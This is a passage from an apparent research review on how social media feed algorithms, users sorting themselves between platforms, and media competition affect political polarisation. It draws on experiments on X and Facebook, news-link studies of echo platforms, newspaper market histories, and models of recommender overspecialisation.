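### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Neither of those experiments tested a ranking that a platform uses. In the summer of 2023, X let people choose between its algorithmic feed and a chronological one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one or the other for about seven weeks. Because they knew which feed each person had used before, they could separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

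Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, they moved 0.12 standard deviations to the right (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, they gave higher priority to issues such as immigration and crime, and were more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on the same index (estimate 0.02), and a small sample doesn't explain this, because that group had 3,759 people. Neither switch affected affective polarisation or which party people supported.

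The algorithm showed people more conservative posts and, to a lesser extent, more liberal ones. It also showed them more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations. People who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists. In chronological order, the share of conservative accounts in their feeds would be 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never switched (interval 2.6 to 15.5). Turning the algorithm off therefore leaves part of its influence in place, through the accounts people followed while using it.

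The shift to the right appeared to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. If so, the algorithm increased ideological polarisation between Republicans and Democrats without making them more hostile to each other. Gauthier and colleagues warn that their sample is too small to compare these groups reliably.

### Why the results differ

Much of the difference comes from what the researchers changed. Demoting like-minded sources on Facebook reduced uncivil posts only from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw, or by about one post a day. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all the hostile posts from feeds that had contained many. The two studies defined hostility differently, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. The results suggest that a post's tone affects people's feelings about the other party more than the politics of whoever posted it does.

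X also carries more political content than Facebook. In Gauthier and colleagues' data, about half of all posts on X were political, compared with 6.9% for the median user on Facebook. Piccardi and colleagues' result doesn't apply to people who see little politics on X, because the study excluded anyone whose feed was less than 5% political.

Separating hostility from ideology resolves some of the apparent conflict between these studies. Piccardi and colleagues asked how people felt about the other party, not what they thought about policy. Gauthier and colleagues found no change in hostility, but they did find a change in opinions about current events, which may be easier to shift than lifelong loyalties. The Facebook experiment measured both hostility and ideology and found no change in either.

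Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the earlier studies found no effect because people kept following the accounts that an algorithm had once recommended. This could explain the result for chronological feeds, since nearly everyone in that experiment had used the algorithm for years. It explains less well the result of Nyhan and colleagues, who demoted like-minded accounts that people already followed. Switching X's algorithm on may also have had a different effect from switching it off because the two groups of users already differed. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but not for traits they couldn't observe, such as a desire for control.

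Stray and colleagues found a slightly smaller reduction in hostility after six months of a better feed than Piccardi and colleagues found after one week. If small effects added up steadily, the six-month reduction should have been far larger. The treatments differed, but the results fit the idea that people's feelings soon settle at a new level and don't keep changing.

### From one user to a whole society

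All these experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals whose friends, newspapers and politicians stayed as they were. Cunningham, an economist who used to work at Facebook and Twitter, argues in *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* that they therefore can't show whether social media has polarised a country. Cunningham puts the effect of the 2020 experiments on affective polarisation at less than 0.03 standard deviations, compared with a rise of 1.1 standard deviations across the United States over 40 years. But the experiments altered only part of the feed, for a short time, after Facebook had already reduced partisan content. Cunningham's rough guess is that the total effect of social media is 10 or 20 times as large as such experiments would measure.

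Social media's contribution would then be at most 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations, or between a quarter and just over half of the rise in polarisation. Cunningham also writes that the results are consistent with social media having caused all of the rise, which would require a multiplier of more than 36.

In the model of drifting opinions, a short experiment could miss a large effect. Suppose a one-sided feed would eventually move a person by 0.5 standard deviations, she sees 18 political posts a day, and α is 0.00005. After eight weeks she has moved 5% of the way, or 0.025 standard deviations, which is too small for most of the experiments to distinguish from zero. After a year she has moved 28% of the way, and after five years 81%. This assumes the effects of posts never wear off, but Nyhan and colleagues note that the effects of political information are often temporary.

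People also influence one another. Suppose changing one resident's feed in the invented town moves her opinion by *d*, and everyone also takes on a fraction *k* of the average change among the people they know. If the app Alder changed everybody's feed, everyone's opinion would move by *d*/(1 − *k*). When *k* is 0.5, this doubles the effect. Social influence alone would multiply the effect by ten only if *k* were 0.9, which seems implausibly high. Stray and colleagues expect a further effect because politicians and journalists, who post for a living, have little reason to write differently for a few thousand study participants but might do so if a whole platform changed its ranking.

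The experiments address some parts of the objection better than others. In Somazzi and colleagues' model, feeds on one platform can polarise people while an experiment on another finds no effect. Stray and colleagues reduced this problem by changing three platforms at once. Nyhan and colleagues checked whether people made up for the missing posts by turning to like-minded media elsewhere, and ruled out an increase of more than 0.07 standard deviations in participants' reported use of such media. Gauthier and colleagues cite a study in which people who left Facebook in 2018 became less polarised, so a more drastic treatment can have a measurable effect, but those people's friends stayed on Facebook. To measure how people influence one another, a platform would have to change its ranking for whole towns or circles of friends and compare them with others, which none of these experiments did.

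Cunningham nevertheless doubts that social media accounts for most of the rise in affective polarisation. It had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, and much of the growth since 2014 was among people without internet access. Talk radio and cable television also spread partisan material. Cunningham adds that other countries have not seen a similar increase, but Stray and colleagues cite research showing long-term increases elsewhere.

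### Could a mixed feed be more polarising?

Most of these experiments are based on the assumption that, if feeds influence people, less one-sided feeds should bring people closer together. Two theoretical papers from 2026 describe conditions under which this wouldn't happen.

*Platform-Induced Coordination* (Chitiva and Hernández, 2026) models left-leaning and right-leaning users who decide how to act politically, for instance how actively to campaign. Each user wants to act in line with her own leaning and with the general mood, which she infers from posts, while staying close to what others do. The platform decides who sees whose posts. Chitiva and Hernández measure polarisation as the spread of all users' actions, and show that it can be greater when users see only the other side's posts than when they see only their own side's.

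Echo chambers can lower the variance of people's actions because they make the people inside them act alike. Suppose that in separate echo chambers everyone on the left acts at 0.4 and everyone on the right at 0.6. The variance is 0.01. If each side instead sees only the other's posts, the averages might move to 0.45 and 0.55. But people on the same side no longer share the same information, so half of each side might act 0.1 above its average and half 0.1 below. The variance rises to 0.0125, even though the distance between the two sides' averages has halved. By that distance, the echo chambers are still more polarised in this example. The model assumes that users don't work out how the platform selects their feeds and don't choose their posts strategically.

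In *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model*, Araújo (2026) instead assumes that people move away from views they find too distant. On an opinion scale from −1 to 1, a post less than 0.3 from a person's opinion attracts her, one 0.3 to 0.9 away has no effect, and one further away repels her. Once the population has split into two distant camps, they move apart at a speed proportional to the share of posts each sees from the other. When the camps are at −0.5 and 0.5, that share is 50% under a neutral feed and, with Araújo's settings, 1.8% under a feed that favours similar opinions. The camps therefore separate 28 times as fast under the neutral feed. In the simulations, the neutral feed pushed everyone to the extremes, while the feed of similar opinions left people an average of 0.79 from the centre when the run ended.

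Without repulsion, the ranking reverses, and the neutral feed brings people together while the other preserves echo chambers. Araújo calls repulsion contested. In one well-known field experiment, Republicans who saw liberal posts for a month became more conservative, but laboratory experiments have found little sign of repulsion. The Facebook experiment is also evidence against repulsion, since people saw more from the other side without becoming measurably more hostile. But those posts came mostly from friends and pages they already followed, and people may react differently to posts from strangers.

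## Are populations dividing between platforms, and why?

Platform sorting is the movement of users to platforms whose other users or content match their politics. An experiment that changes the ranking on one platform can't show what happens when people leave it for another. If enough people move, they create echo platforms, which are dominated by one political camp. Many American conservatives joined Parler and later Truth Social, and many liberals joined Bluesky. The news links that people post suggest that the country is dividing between platforms, but surveys of which platforms people use suggest that only a small part of the country is.

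### Judging a platform by its news links

Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "echo platform" in *Ideological Fragmentation of the Social Media Ecosystem*. They collected 117 million links from posts about the 2020 presidential election on Facebook, Twitter, Reddit, YouTube and five smaller "alt-tech" platforms known for hosting far-right material. Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that rates news sites, labels many of the linked sites by political leaning. The researchers turned these labels into scores from −1 (extreme left) to 1 (extreme right) and gave each active user the average score of the links they posted. A user who posted three links to left-centre sites (−0.33 each) and one to a right-wing site (0.66) would score −0.08.

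Users on Facebook and Twitter formed two clusters, one on the left and one on the right, and their scores had a variance of 0.16. Users on Gab and Parler clustered on the right, with a variance of 0.06. About two thirds of the links there led to sites the researchers classed as questionable, compared with 16% on Twitter.

Reddit's variance was only 0.04, with users clustered on the left, and Di Martino and colleagues concluded that it functioned more like an echo platform than the other mainstream sites did. But all their Reddit posts came from r/politics, one of the site's many forums, so the data show that this forum leans left but provide little evidence about the rest of Reddit.

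A link is also an imperfect sign of what someone believes. Voat, a Reddit alternative that has since closed, carried a fair number of links to left-leaning sites. Almost 90% of those links came from six forums, most of which were right-wing or conspiracist, and people there may have posted them in mockery.

People on alt-tech platforms such as Gab and Parler still paid attention to what happened on Twitter. The researchers counted how often posts on one platform linked to another, and compared this with the number expected from the total links each platform sent and received. The alt-tech platforms mostly linked to one another more than expected, but users of every platform also linked to Twitter more than expected.

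### Twitter's old audience

Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to the 2024 election in *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem*. They studied Facebook, Reddit, YouTube and Twitter (now X) in 2020 and 2024, and Bluesky and Truth Social in 2024 only. On Twitter, the share of labelled links that went to left and left-centre sites fell from 64% in 2020 to 44% in 2024. Links on Bluesky went mostly to left and left-centre sites, and links on Truth Social went mostly to right and extreme-right sites.

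The researchers also examined which links attracted likes, replies and other engagement. If left-wing sites account for 20% of a platform's links and 30% of its engagement, their ratio of engagement to links is 1.5. One very popular site could produce such a ratio by chance. To allow for this, they shuffled the political labels among the sites 1,000 times, keeping each site's links and engagement unchanged, and checked whether the real ratio stood out from the shuffled ones.

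On every platform except Truth Social, centrist sites got less engagement than their share of links would predict. Right-leaning sites supplied only about 21,000 of Bluesky's 305,000 labelled links, and got significantly less engagement than even that small share would predict. On X in 2024, only left-wing sites got significantly more engagement than expected, which suggests that many left-leaning users were still there.

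To compare whole platforms, Di Martino and colleagues took the 20 news sites with the most engagement on each platform in each year, 79 different sites in all. They then calculated the fraction of a platform's engagement that went to each site. If these fractions are $a_i$ on one platform and $b_i$ on another, the similarity of the two is

$$\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

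The similarity is 1 if the platforms' fractions of engagement are identical and 0 if they have no sites in common. Two platforms that split their engagement 50–30–20 and 20–30–50 among the same three sites have a similarity of 0.76.

The similarity between each platform in 2020 and the same platform in 2024 was 0.80 for YouTube, 0.72 for Reddit, 0.66 for Facebook and 0.48 for Twitter (now X). Bluesky's similarity to the Twitter of 2020 was 0.61, so by this measure Bluesky resembled the old Twitter more than X did. The combined leanings of X's and Bluesky's users in 2024 also look much like those of Twitter's users in 2020. These results suggest that part of Twitter's left-leaning audience moved to Bluesky.

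The paper overstates the resemblance when it calls the two platforms' engagement patterns nearly identical, since their similarity score of 0.61 is lower than Facebook's similarity to its own past. The score also depends mostly on the biggest sites, because it multiplies sites' shares of engagement, so large shares dominate (Fox News alone had 49% of the engagement on YouTube in 2020). Some of the change on Twitter may come from the data, since the 2020 data had almost 70 million labelled links, while the 2024 data came from a different collection and had only 1.5 million.

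People who stayed on Twitter mostly kept their politics. Among 6,786 users who posted at least ten times in both years, 96.2% of those on the left in 2020 were still on the left in 2024, and 87.4% of those on the right were still on the right. The change in Twitter's links doesn't seem to come from liberals turning conservative. A larger proportion of users on the right crossed to the left than the reverse, although random variation in what people post could explain that. The benchmark allows for a lot of random variation, since it lets a user's average vary as much as her individual posts do.

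These findings cover only people who share news links, and a single agency labelled those links. Only 1,192 Truth Social users and 4,353 Bluesky users in the data had shared five or more labelled links. The researchers didn't track anyone from Twitter to Bluesky, and they acknowledge that their data can't establish why people moved.

### Who uses what

Surveys also cover people who never post. The Pew Research Center asked 5,511 American adults in the first half of 2026 which platforms they ever use. In the table, the last column shows what percentage of a platform's partisan users would be Republican if the two parties had equally many supporters. The figures for Bluesky come from Pew's 2025 survey, as reported in *Okay, which of you are still using Facebook?*

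| Platform | Republicans who use it | Democrats who use it | Republican share of its partisan users |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 84% | 86% | 49% |
| Facebook | 74% | 68% | 52% |
| Instagram | 47% | 56% | 46% |
| TikTok | 33% | 42% | 44% |
| X | 20% | 19% | 51% |
| Truth Social | 7% | 1% | 88% |
| Bluesky (2025) | 1% | 8% | 11% |

Truth Social and Bluesky are clearly echo platforms, even though rounding makes their figures in the last column approximate. They are also tiny, with about 4% of adults using each. Truth Social's growth from 3% in 2025 is within the margin of error. Only 2% of adults regularly get news on either, compared with 38% on Facebook, 35% on YouTube and 12% on X, according to Pew figures in HispanicAd's *Social Media and News Fact Sheet*.

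X's audience has changed politically without becoming one-sided. Gottfried and Park (2025) report in *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* that the share of Democrats using X fell from 26% in 2023 to 19% in 2025, while the share of Republicans using it rose from 20% to 24%. By 2026 the Republican figure was back to 20%, and the gap between the parties had almost closed.

The audiences of the large platforms overlap heavily. Since 84% of Republicans use YouTube and 74% use Facebook, at least 58% must use both. The same calculation gives at least 54% for Democrats. Most supporters of each party are therefore on the same two platforms. They may see different content there, but that would divide them by feed rather than by platform.

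Törnberg (2026), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, used two large election surveys to compare platforms in 2020 and 2024. The average American, including people who used no platforms, used 2.69 in 2020 and 2.61 in 2024. All the major platforms had more Democratic than Republican voters among their users in both years, but the imbalance shrank, so in this respect they became less divided. Smaller platforms outside the survey's list moved about 20 percentage points towards the Democrats, which fits the growth of Bluesky, but their total audience barely grew.

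The change was much larger among people who post. Törnberg weighted Twitter's users by how often they said they posted, and found that Democratic voters led Republican voters by about 56 percentage points in 2020. By 2024 Republicans had a modest lead, a swing of about 73 points. Twitter's users as a whole still leaned slightly Democratic, because many Democrats kept visiting but posted much less. On both Twitter and Facebook, the most affectively polarised people, those with the largest gap between their feelings towards the two parties, posted about politics most often, so political posts come disproportionately from them.

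A platform can become more balanced while the population becomes more divided. Suppose 78 Democrats and 22 Republicans post equally often on Twitter and everyone sees a random sample of the posts, so Republicans write 22% of what Democrats see. If 62 of the Democrats move to a platform of their own, 16 Democrats and 22 Republicans remain. The old platform is now closer to an even split, and Republicans write 58% of what its remaining Democrats see. But the Democrats who left see no Republican posts, so the average share across all 78 Democrats falls to 12%. A study of the old platform alone would find less of an echo chamber than before.

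Republicans now write most of the political posts on the platform. If its feed showed everyone a random sample of posts, Democrats who stopped posting but kept reading would therefore see more from Republicans than they did in 2020.

### Why people move

Parler offers the best evidence on moderation, because it worked much like Twitter but promised not to remove legal posts. Chellappa, Gomez and Zhang (2025), in *Multihoming on Social Media Platforms*, searched Twitter for the usernames of all 13.27 million accounts ever opened on Parler. They found a match for 45.9%, and in 92.1% of those matches the Twitter account was opened first. This method misses people who used different names on the two platforms, and it may match different people who chose the same name. It also doesn't show whether people kept using both platforms.

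The proportion of new Parler users who were also on Twitter rose by 10.0 to 11.7 percentage points after Twitter tightened its rules on COVID-19 posts in early 2020, and by 6.8 to 7.5 points after Twitter labelled a post by President Trump as potential misinformation. The proportion didn't rise after the conservative commentators Candace Owens and Dan Bongino endorsed Parler, although more people joined. This suggests that Twitter users were reacting to Twitter's rules and hadn't simply heard of Parler for the first time.

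But the first jump may have been brief. In the two months between the COVID-19 rules and the label on Trump's post, the proportion averaged 35%, lower than the previous period's average of 45%.

People may also join a platform because others like them are already there. Chellappa and colleagues find that Twitter users were more likely to join Parler when many other Twitter users had already done so, while the number of newcomers without Twitter accounts made little difference. But their regression predicts the running total of Twitter users on Parler from the previous total. Successive totals would be almost equal whatever made people join, so this is weak evidence that people followed one another.

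Moderation can also move whole communities at once, whether or not their members want to leave. In June 2020, Reddit banned r/The_Donald, a forum with nearly 800,000 members. That year, 58% of the news and other external links on Scored, an alt-tech platform, were posted to a forum that Trump's supporters created after the ban. Parler's users had not lost interest in it when Google and Apple removed it from their app stores and Amazon stopped hosting it after the Capitol riot of January 2021. All three companies objected to its lack of moderation.

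Moderation rules may affect how large communities are as well as which platform they use. *Identifying and characterizing ideologically homogeneous clusters on Twitter and Parler* (2025) finds that like-minded groups discussing the 2020 election were larger on Parler than on Twitter. One explanation it offers is that partisan groups on a moderated platform split into smaller ones to avoid attention, which they don't need to do where there are few rules.

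The causes are harder to separate in the move from Twitter to Bluesky. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, it relaxed its moderation. A Democrat might have left because of that, because of Musk's politics, or because her feed showed too many conservative activists. In their 2023 experiment, Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm promoted such activists' posts. Each departure would also have left the person's friends with fewer allies on the platform, and in the model of Banisch and colleagues, that is enough to keep people leaving. *Echo chambers can emerge without algorithmic personalization or a preference for homogeneity* (2026) describes the cause of such sorting as unresolved.

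The timing of sign-ups gives some evidence against the learning explanation, at least for Parler. People who open an account elsewhere within days of a policy announcement are probably reacting to the announcement, not to a recommendation model that has gradually become a worse fit for them. No comparable test exists for Bluesky, and X's feed may have slowly become less suited to Democrats.

### Divided audiences and divided models

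Nearly all of this evidence concerns audiences. People sorting themselves between platforms could create the loyalties that the overspecialisation trap requires, but the trap also occurs only if the platform lacks data on people who need different recommendations.

X doesn't seem to lack data on Democrats, since about as many Democrats as Republicans use it. When Democrats stop posting, X has fewer liberal posts to recommend, but it can still learn from what they read, like and skip.

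Truth Social and Bluesky are more likely cases. Only about one in eight or nine of their partisan users comes from the other party, and they may be unusual. The audiences also seem to want different news. In the 2020 data, the similarity between the most-linked sites on mainstream and alt-tech platforms generally stayed below 0.5. A model trained on Bluesky's users might therefore make poor recommendations for a typical Republican. But none of these studies measured how well any platform's model works for people who don't use that platform, so the full-population risk of these models is unknown.

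TikTok's American joint venture is a more direct case, because the owners are dividing the model itself, under a law that required separation from ByteDance. ByteDance still owns the algorithm and lets the venture adjust it for American users, according to Fortune. In *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel quotes a March letter in which the venture said it was "retraining, testing, and updating" the recommender on American data. The office relied on this letter when it concluded that federal employees could use the app on government devices.

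In May, Senator Markey's office asked the venture whether it would retrain the whole recommender or only parts of it, whether the training data would include people's behaviour or just their profiles, and what data would go back to ByteDance.

The answers would determine how much the American model can specialise. If the venture continues training ByteDance's model, the model may keep much of what it learned from other countries. If the venture starts afresh, the new model would probably still be good for most people, because it would have so many American users to learn from. The people most likely to lose are Americans whose tastes resemble those of viewers abroad. For a Brazilian in Boston who watches comedy in Portuguese, the most useful data may come from Brazil. She couldn't switch to the foreign version, as users in the learning models can, because users are divided by country.

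Researchers have so far looked for effects on censorship. After the takeover in January, users complained that TikTok was suppressing criticism of Trump and of immigration enforcement, as well as posts about the shooting of the Minneapolis protester Alex Pretti. In Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?*, Guinaudeau, Rutherford and colleagues compared videos on these subjects with videos on topics such as recipes and the Oscars, more than 100,000 in all. New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported that views of every topic fell to almost zero around the time of a data-centre outage and then began to recover. The researchers concluded that the outage was a more likely cause than censorship and found no evidence of larger changes.

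Their analysis appeared within about two weeks of the takeover, probably too early for retraining to have had much effect. They also counted views by topic, whereas overspecialisation would make the feed suit some groups of users less well than before. Researchers could look for this by running identical automated accounts in the United States and Canada as the models diverge. They could also repeat the 2024 audit by Ibrahim and colleagues to see whether the partisan mix has changed. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published either comparison.

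## Do rivals or the pursuit of engagement matter more?

If rivalry divides audiences, the divisions should grow or shrink when a competitor enters or leaves the market. A change in how a platform ranks content should have that effect, even if its rivals stay the same, if the pursuit of engagement is the cause. Some of the most detailed evidence on rivalry comes from newspapers, because researchers can compare hundreds of local markets with different numbers of papers. The evidence on the pursuit of engagement comes from two changes that Facebook made to its feed.

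### Newspapers that chose a party

In 1924, most American daily newspapers were or had been affiliated with the Republican or Democratic party. In *Competition and Ideological Diversity*, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson (2014) studied 1,338 of these papers in cities of 3,000 to 100,000 people. Of these cities, 338 had more than one paper, and just over half of those had papers from both parties.

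Owners opening a newspaper in a Republican city had a reason to make it Republican, because readers preferred papers of their own party. But if the city already had a Republican paper, a Democratic one would face less direct competition. At first glance, the existing paper's party seems to have made little difference. The second paper to open was Republican in 51% of cities where the first was Republican, and in 48% of cities where the first was Democratic.

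These figures combine the effects of competition and local tastes. To separate them, Gentzkow and colleagues paired each city with one of similar size in the same state, 100 to 400 kilometres away. The two were close enough to have similar politics but too far apart for their papers to compete. In the paired city, the second paper was Republican in 64% of cases if the original city's first paper was Republican, and in 31% if it was Democratic. Similar tastes alone therefore produce a gap of 33 percentage points, which competition within a city reduces to three.

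The researchers then estimated a model of readers, papers and advertisers, and simulated the market under different conditions.

| Simulated market | Cities with both parties' papers | Households living in those cities | Households reading both parties' papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated for 1924 | 143 | 22% | 2.9% |
| Papers choose a party as if they had no rivals | 68 | 11% | 1.4% |
| One owner controls all of a city's papers | 62 | 11% | 1.1% |
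| Rival papers agree on advertising rates | 225 | 31% | 5.2% |

Competition made newspapers differ more politically, as many of the economic models predict, but it also led more households to read newspapers from both sides. However, weaker competition for advertisers increases diversity (last row), because higher advertising income allows more newspapers to survive. The number of cities with at least two newspapers rises from 256 to 400.

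The final column doesn't capture one change in the other direction. If a Democratic household reads the only paper in town, which is Republican, and switches when a Democratic paper opens, it reads one party's paper both before and after. The measure therefore doesn't change, although the household now hears less from the other side.

Gentzkow and colleagues measured the diversity of the newspapers available and estimated what individuals read, but they did not measure polarisation. Their model treats voters' views as fixed because they had earlier found that the arrival or closure of a partisan newspaper didn't change the parties' expected vote shares. Those shares could stay the same even if each party's supporters became more extreme or more hostile.

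### What new competitors did to local news

*Lessons from new evidence on the consequences of increased media competition* (Cagé, 2017) examined 287 French local dailies between 1944 and 2014, comparing counties where a new paper opened with similar counties where none opened in the same years. A new paper reduced the circulation of existing papers by nearly 20% and the number of journalists they employed by 19% to 35%. Some journalists moved to the new paper, but the county's total number of journalists didn't rise. More newsrooms were therefore covering much the same events, each with fewer people.

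Using data from 2005 to 2012, Cagé found that an additional newspaper reduced the share of hard news, such as public affairs, by 9% to 13%. It also lowered turnout in mayoral elections by about 0.3 percentage points. Counties with and without new newspapers had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes the comparison more credible. But publishers may choose to open in counties that are about to change in ways that earlier trends don't reveal.

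The journal version, *Media competition, information provision and political participation* (2019), reports that in the recent period the effects were stronger where the population was more homogeneous. Newspapers there compete for the same readers, so each has less money for reporting. In Perego and Yuksel's model, by contrast, competition does harm because voters have different interests. Cagé measured the supply of news and participation in elections, not individual news diets or polarisation.

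*Media Competition and News Diets* (Angelucci, Cagé and Sinkinson, 2020) examines how television, a different kind of competitor, affected American newspapers between 1944 and 1964. Television reached larger and richer cities first, so simply comparing cities with and without it would confuse its effects with those of size and wealth. But the federal regulator stopped issuing broadcasting licences from 1948 to 1952, mainly because of engineering problems. Some mid-sized cities got television just before the freeze, while similar cities had to wait until it ended.

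Television reduced newspaper circulation by 3.1%. Papers printed 6.6% fewer stories in total and 10.1% fewer original local stories, but the number of national stories from news agencies hardly changed. Since television offered mostly national news, the news people consumed became more national. Angelucci and colleagues inferred this last change from what the two media offered and didn't follow individual readers.

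They also found less split-ticket voting (supporting one party for president and another for Congress), but their data are county totals, which can't show how individuals voted. The 2022 version of *Media Competition and News Diets* describes the result more cautiously, as closer agreement between parties' vote shares in the two elections. This result is closer to polarisation than the other newspaper results, but people can vote consistently for one party without holding more extreme views or disliking the other side. Television's national focus, rather than the presence of another competitor, might also have caused the change.

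### Do these results apply to personalised feeds?

The findings on partisanship apply mainly to a platform's moderation and its owner's reputation, because a platform with personalised feeds, unlike a newspaper, doesn't have to choose a side.

The effects on local reporting don't transfer directly to platforms, because newspapers pay for their own stories, whereas users supply most of a platform's posts for free. But a platform can weaken newspapers by taking their advertising. Angelucci and colleagues draw this parallel between television and the internet, and it holds however a platform ranks its posts.

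A free service still has one reason to differ from a rival, because advertisers pay less for people they can also reach through the rival. In Gentzkow and colleagues' newspaper model, a paper earned $13.47 a year in advertising from a reader who took no other paper, and $7.44 from a reader who also took another. Papers of the same party shared more readers, so a paper could protect its advertising income by choosing the other party. Facebook and TikTok also sell advertising and share users. But to gain exclusive users, they would have to differ enough for people to give up one of the apps, and the average American uses more than two platforms.

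### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Facebook changed its feed to promote what it called meaningful social interactions, giving more weight to shares and reactions and less to passive activity such as clicks. In Germano and colleagues' model, this change should favour extreme political content. They tested this prediction by comparing how opinions changed among people likely to see Facebook's feed and people less likely to. The comparison removes the effect of any event that influenced both groups equally.

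The Italian data come from 26,558 interviews conducted from June 2017 to June 2018. The survey didn't ask about Facebook, so the comparison is between people who used the internet to form political opinions and people who didn't. Before the change, 36% of respondents placed themselves outside the moderate positions of centre, centre-left and centre-right. Afterwards, this share rose by about 5 percentage points more among those who used the internet this way than among those who didn't.

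Affective polarisation also rose more in the internet group, by 0.067 on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.57. The paper describes this as around 0.9 standard deviations, but its figures give about 0.12.

The difference in political positions became significant in the third month after Facebook's change, and Italy held a general election in March 2018. The election could produce the same pattern if people who follow politics online respond to a campaign differently from people who don't. Germano and colleagues found slightly larger effects when they left out the interviews from January to March. This excludes the campaign, but still compares people interviewed before the election with people interviewed after it.

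The United States analysis used 11,234 responses to six Pew surveys between 2016 and 2019, which did ask about Facebook. Before the change, 19% of respondents called themselves very liberal or very conservative. That share then rose by 4 to 7 percentage points more among Facebook users than among users of other social media, although the smallest estimate wasn't statistically significant. Only three surveys came before the change, so it is hard to check whether the gap between the two groups was already growing. The comparison could also be misleading if moderates left Facebook, because the remaining users would be more extreme on average even if nobody had changed their mind.

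Facebook's update changed the weight on shares and reactions. It also reduced the weight of interactions from people outside a user's circle of friends, which made feeds more personalised. The surveys therefore can't show which change mattered.

The estimated effects are roughly 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, whereas the 2020 experiments on Facebook found no significant effect on polarisation. An update for all users could plausibly affect polarisation more than an experiment on scattered individuals. But the surveys lack random assignment, so the election or changes in who used Facebook could also explain the larger estimates.

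### Headlines after Facebook's 2022 announcement

On 19 July 2022 Facebook announced that it was reducing political content in feeds, partly by giving less weight to shares and comments on such posts. *Platforms as Editors* (Shen, 2025) studies how American newspapers responded, using articles whose print and online headlines differed. The print headline serves as a control because the news affects both headlines, while Facebook's ranking should mainly affect the online one.

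Shen scored headlines by whether their phrases were more common among Republicans or Democrats in Congress. One online New York Times headline, about a Republican plan to "Repeal the Affordable Care Act", scored −7.17, which is strongly Democratic. The print headline described the same plan as "Dismantling the Care Act" and scored zero. The score therefore measures phrasing more than argument.

The main comparison covers 3,202 posts from the three weeks before and after the announcement. Before it, each additional point of slant in a print headline, in either direction, went with an extra 0.71 points of difference between the print and online versions, compared with 0.41 points afterwards. The same measure for emotional tone didn't change. Average views per post fell by about 27%, but viewers engaged at much the same rate. This suggests that views fell because Facebook changed what it showed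 people, not because readers lost interest in politics.

After the announcement, editors apparently did less rewriting of print headlines for Facebook. Shen concludes that newspapers moderated their online headlines, but other estimates in the paper suggest that these headlines came closer to print by keeping more of the print headlines' slant, which is not the same as becoming more moderate. Suppose two articles have print headlines with slants of 0 and 2. Before the announcement, the second article's online headline would on average score about 0.7 points higher than the first's. Afterwards, the difference would be about 1.3 points.

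Shen found no similar effect around randomly chosen dates. That makes ordinary fluctuations a less likely explanation, but it can't rule out another event in July 2022 that changed how editors worded political headlines.

Shen also built a model of readers, newspapers and Facebook's algorithm. In the model, Facebook's ranking before the change roughly tripled the advantage that slanted posts would have had from readers' preferences alone. Removing the ranking's direct weight on slant would eliminate about 90% of the extra online slant that could be removed, while removing its weight on engagement would eliminate only 16%.

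Taken literally, these figures are evidence against blaming the pursuit of engagement. But if Facebook's algorithm used political slant to predict engagement, and did so imperfectly, the model could attribute part of the effect of pursuing engagement to a direct preference for slant. The study measured the supply of news, not readers' opinions, so it provides no direct evidence on polarisation.

### Telling the two causes apart

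The newspaper and Facebook studies mostly measured different outcomes, so they can't establish whether rivals or objectives matter more. Only Germano and colleagues measured polarisation. If their results are correct, a platform's objective can polarise people without any change in the number of rivals.

Rivals may still influence which objective a platform chooses. Internal Facebook reports cited by Germano and colleagues suggest that the company made the 2018 change to increase engagement. A company probably worries more about engagement when its users can switch to a rival. If competition leads a platform to reward shares, and rewarding shares polarises people, then rivals and the pursuit of engagement both contribute to polarisation.

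Outages and bans suddenly change the number of available platforms, but the 2021 Facebook outage and TikTok's 2025 shutdown were far too short for competitors to redesign their feeds. Parler's closure in 2021 removed a competitor, but it also removed a platform with lax moderation and a lopsided audience. The people who left Facebook in 2018 gave up one platform, but the market did not change. None of these cases isolates the effect of platform competition on polarisation.

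A better test would combine staggered entry, like that of television, with a deliberate change in ranking. Suppose Alder, the app from the invented town, operates across a whole country, and its rival Birch, which offers similar content, opens in some regions two years later than in others because of technical delays. In both the early and the late regions, Alder ranks by engagement in some, chosen at random, and by what users say they value in others. Researchers survey residents, including those who use neither app, about policy and their feelings towards the other party.

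If ranking by engagement makes people 4 degrees colder towards the other party whether or not Birch is present, competition doesn't affect the harm. If it makes them 4 degrees colder without Birch but only 1 degree colder with it, competition reduces the harm. The test would also need some regions where Alder could still choose its own ranking, because a rival's largest effect may be on that choice.

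## Would learning from rivals, shared data or open feeds reverse the division?

Each explanation of the division suggests a different remedy. If platforms serve outsiders badly because they have no data on them, they could learn from rivals that have it. If people stay on a platform only because their friends are there, regulators could let them reach those friends from another service. If the harm comes from rewarding likes and shares, governments could tax them. Nearly all the evidence on these remedies comes from models and simulations. Some would make platforms' recommendation models more alike without bringing their audiences together.

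### Learning from rivals' predictions

The overspecialisation trap lasts because a platform never observes how its rivals' users respond. Narang and colleagues propose that the platform ask the rivals instead, which they call probing. It has four steps:

1. The platform draws a sample of $n$ user profiles from the whole population. It knows these people's features, such as their age, but not what they like.
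2. It asks one or more rival models what they predict for each profile.
3. It takes the median of the answers and stores it as if it were the person's real response.
4. It trains on its own users as before, but each time a user arrives anywhere in the market, it also takes a training step on one stored example, with weight $p$.

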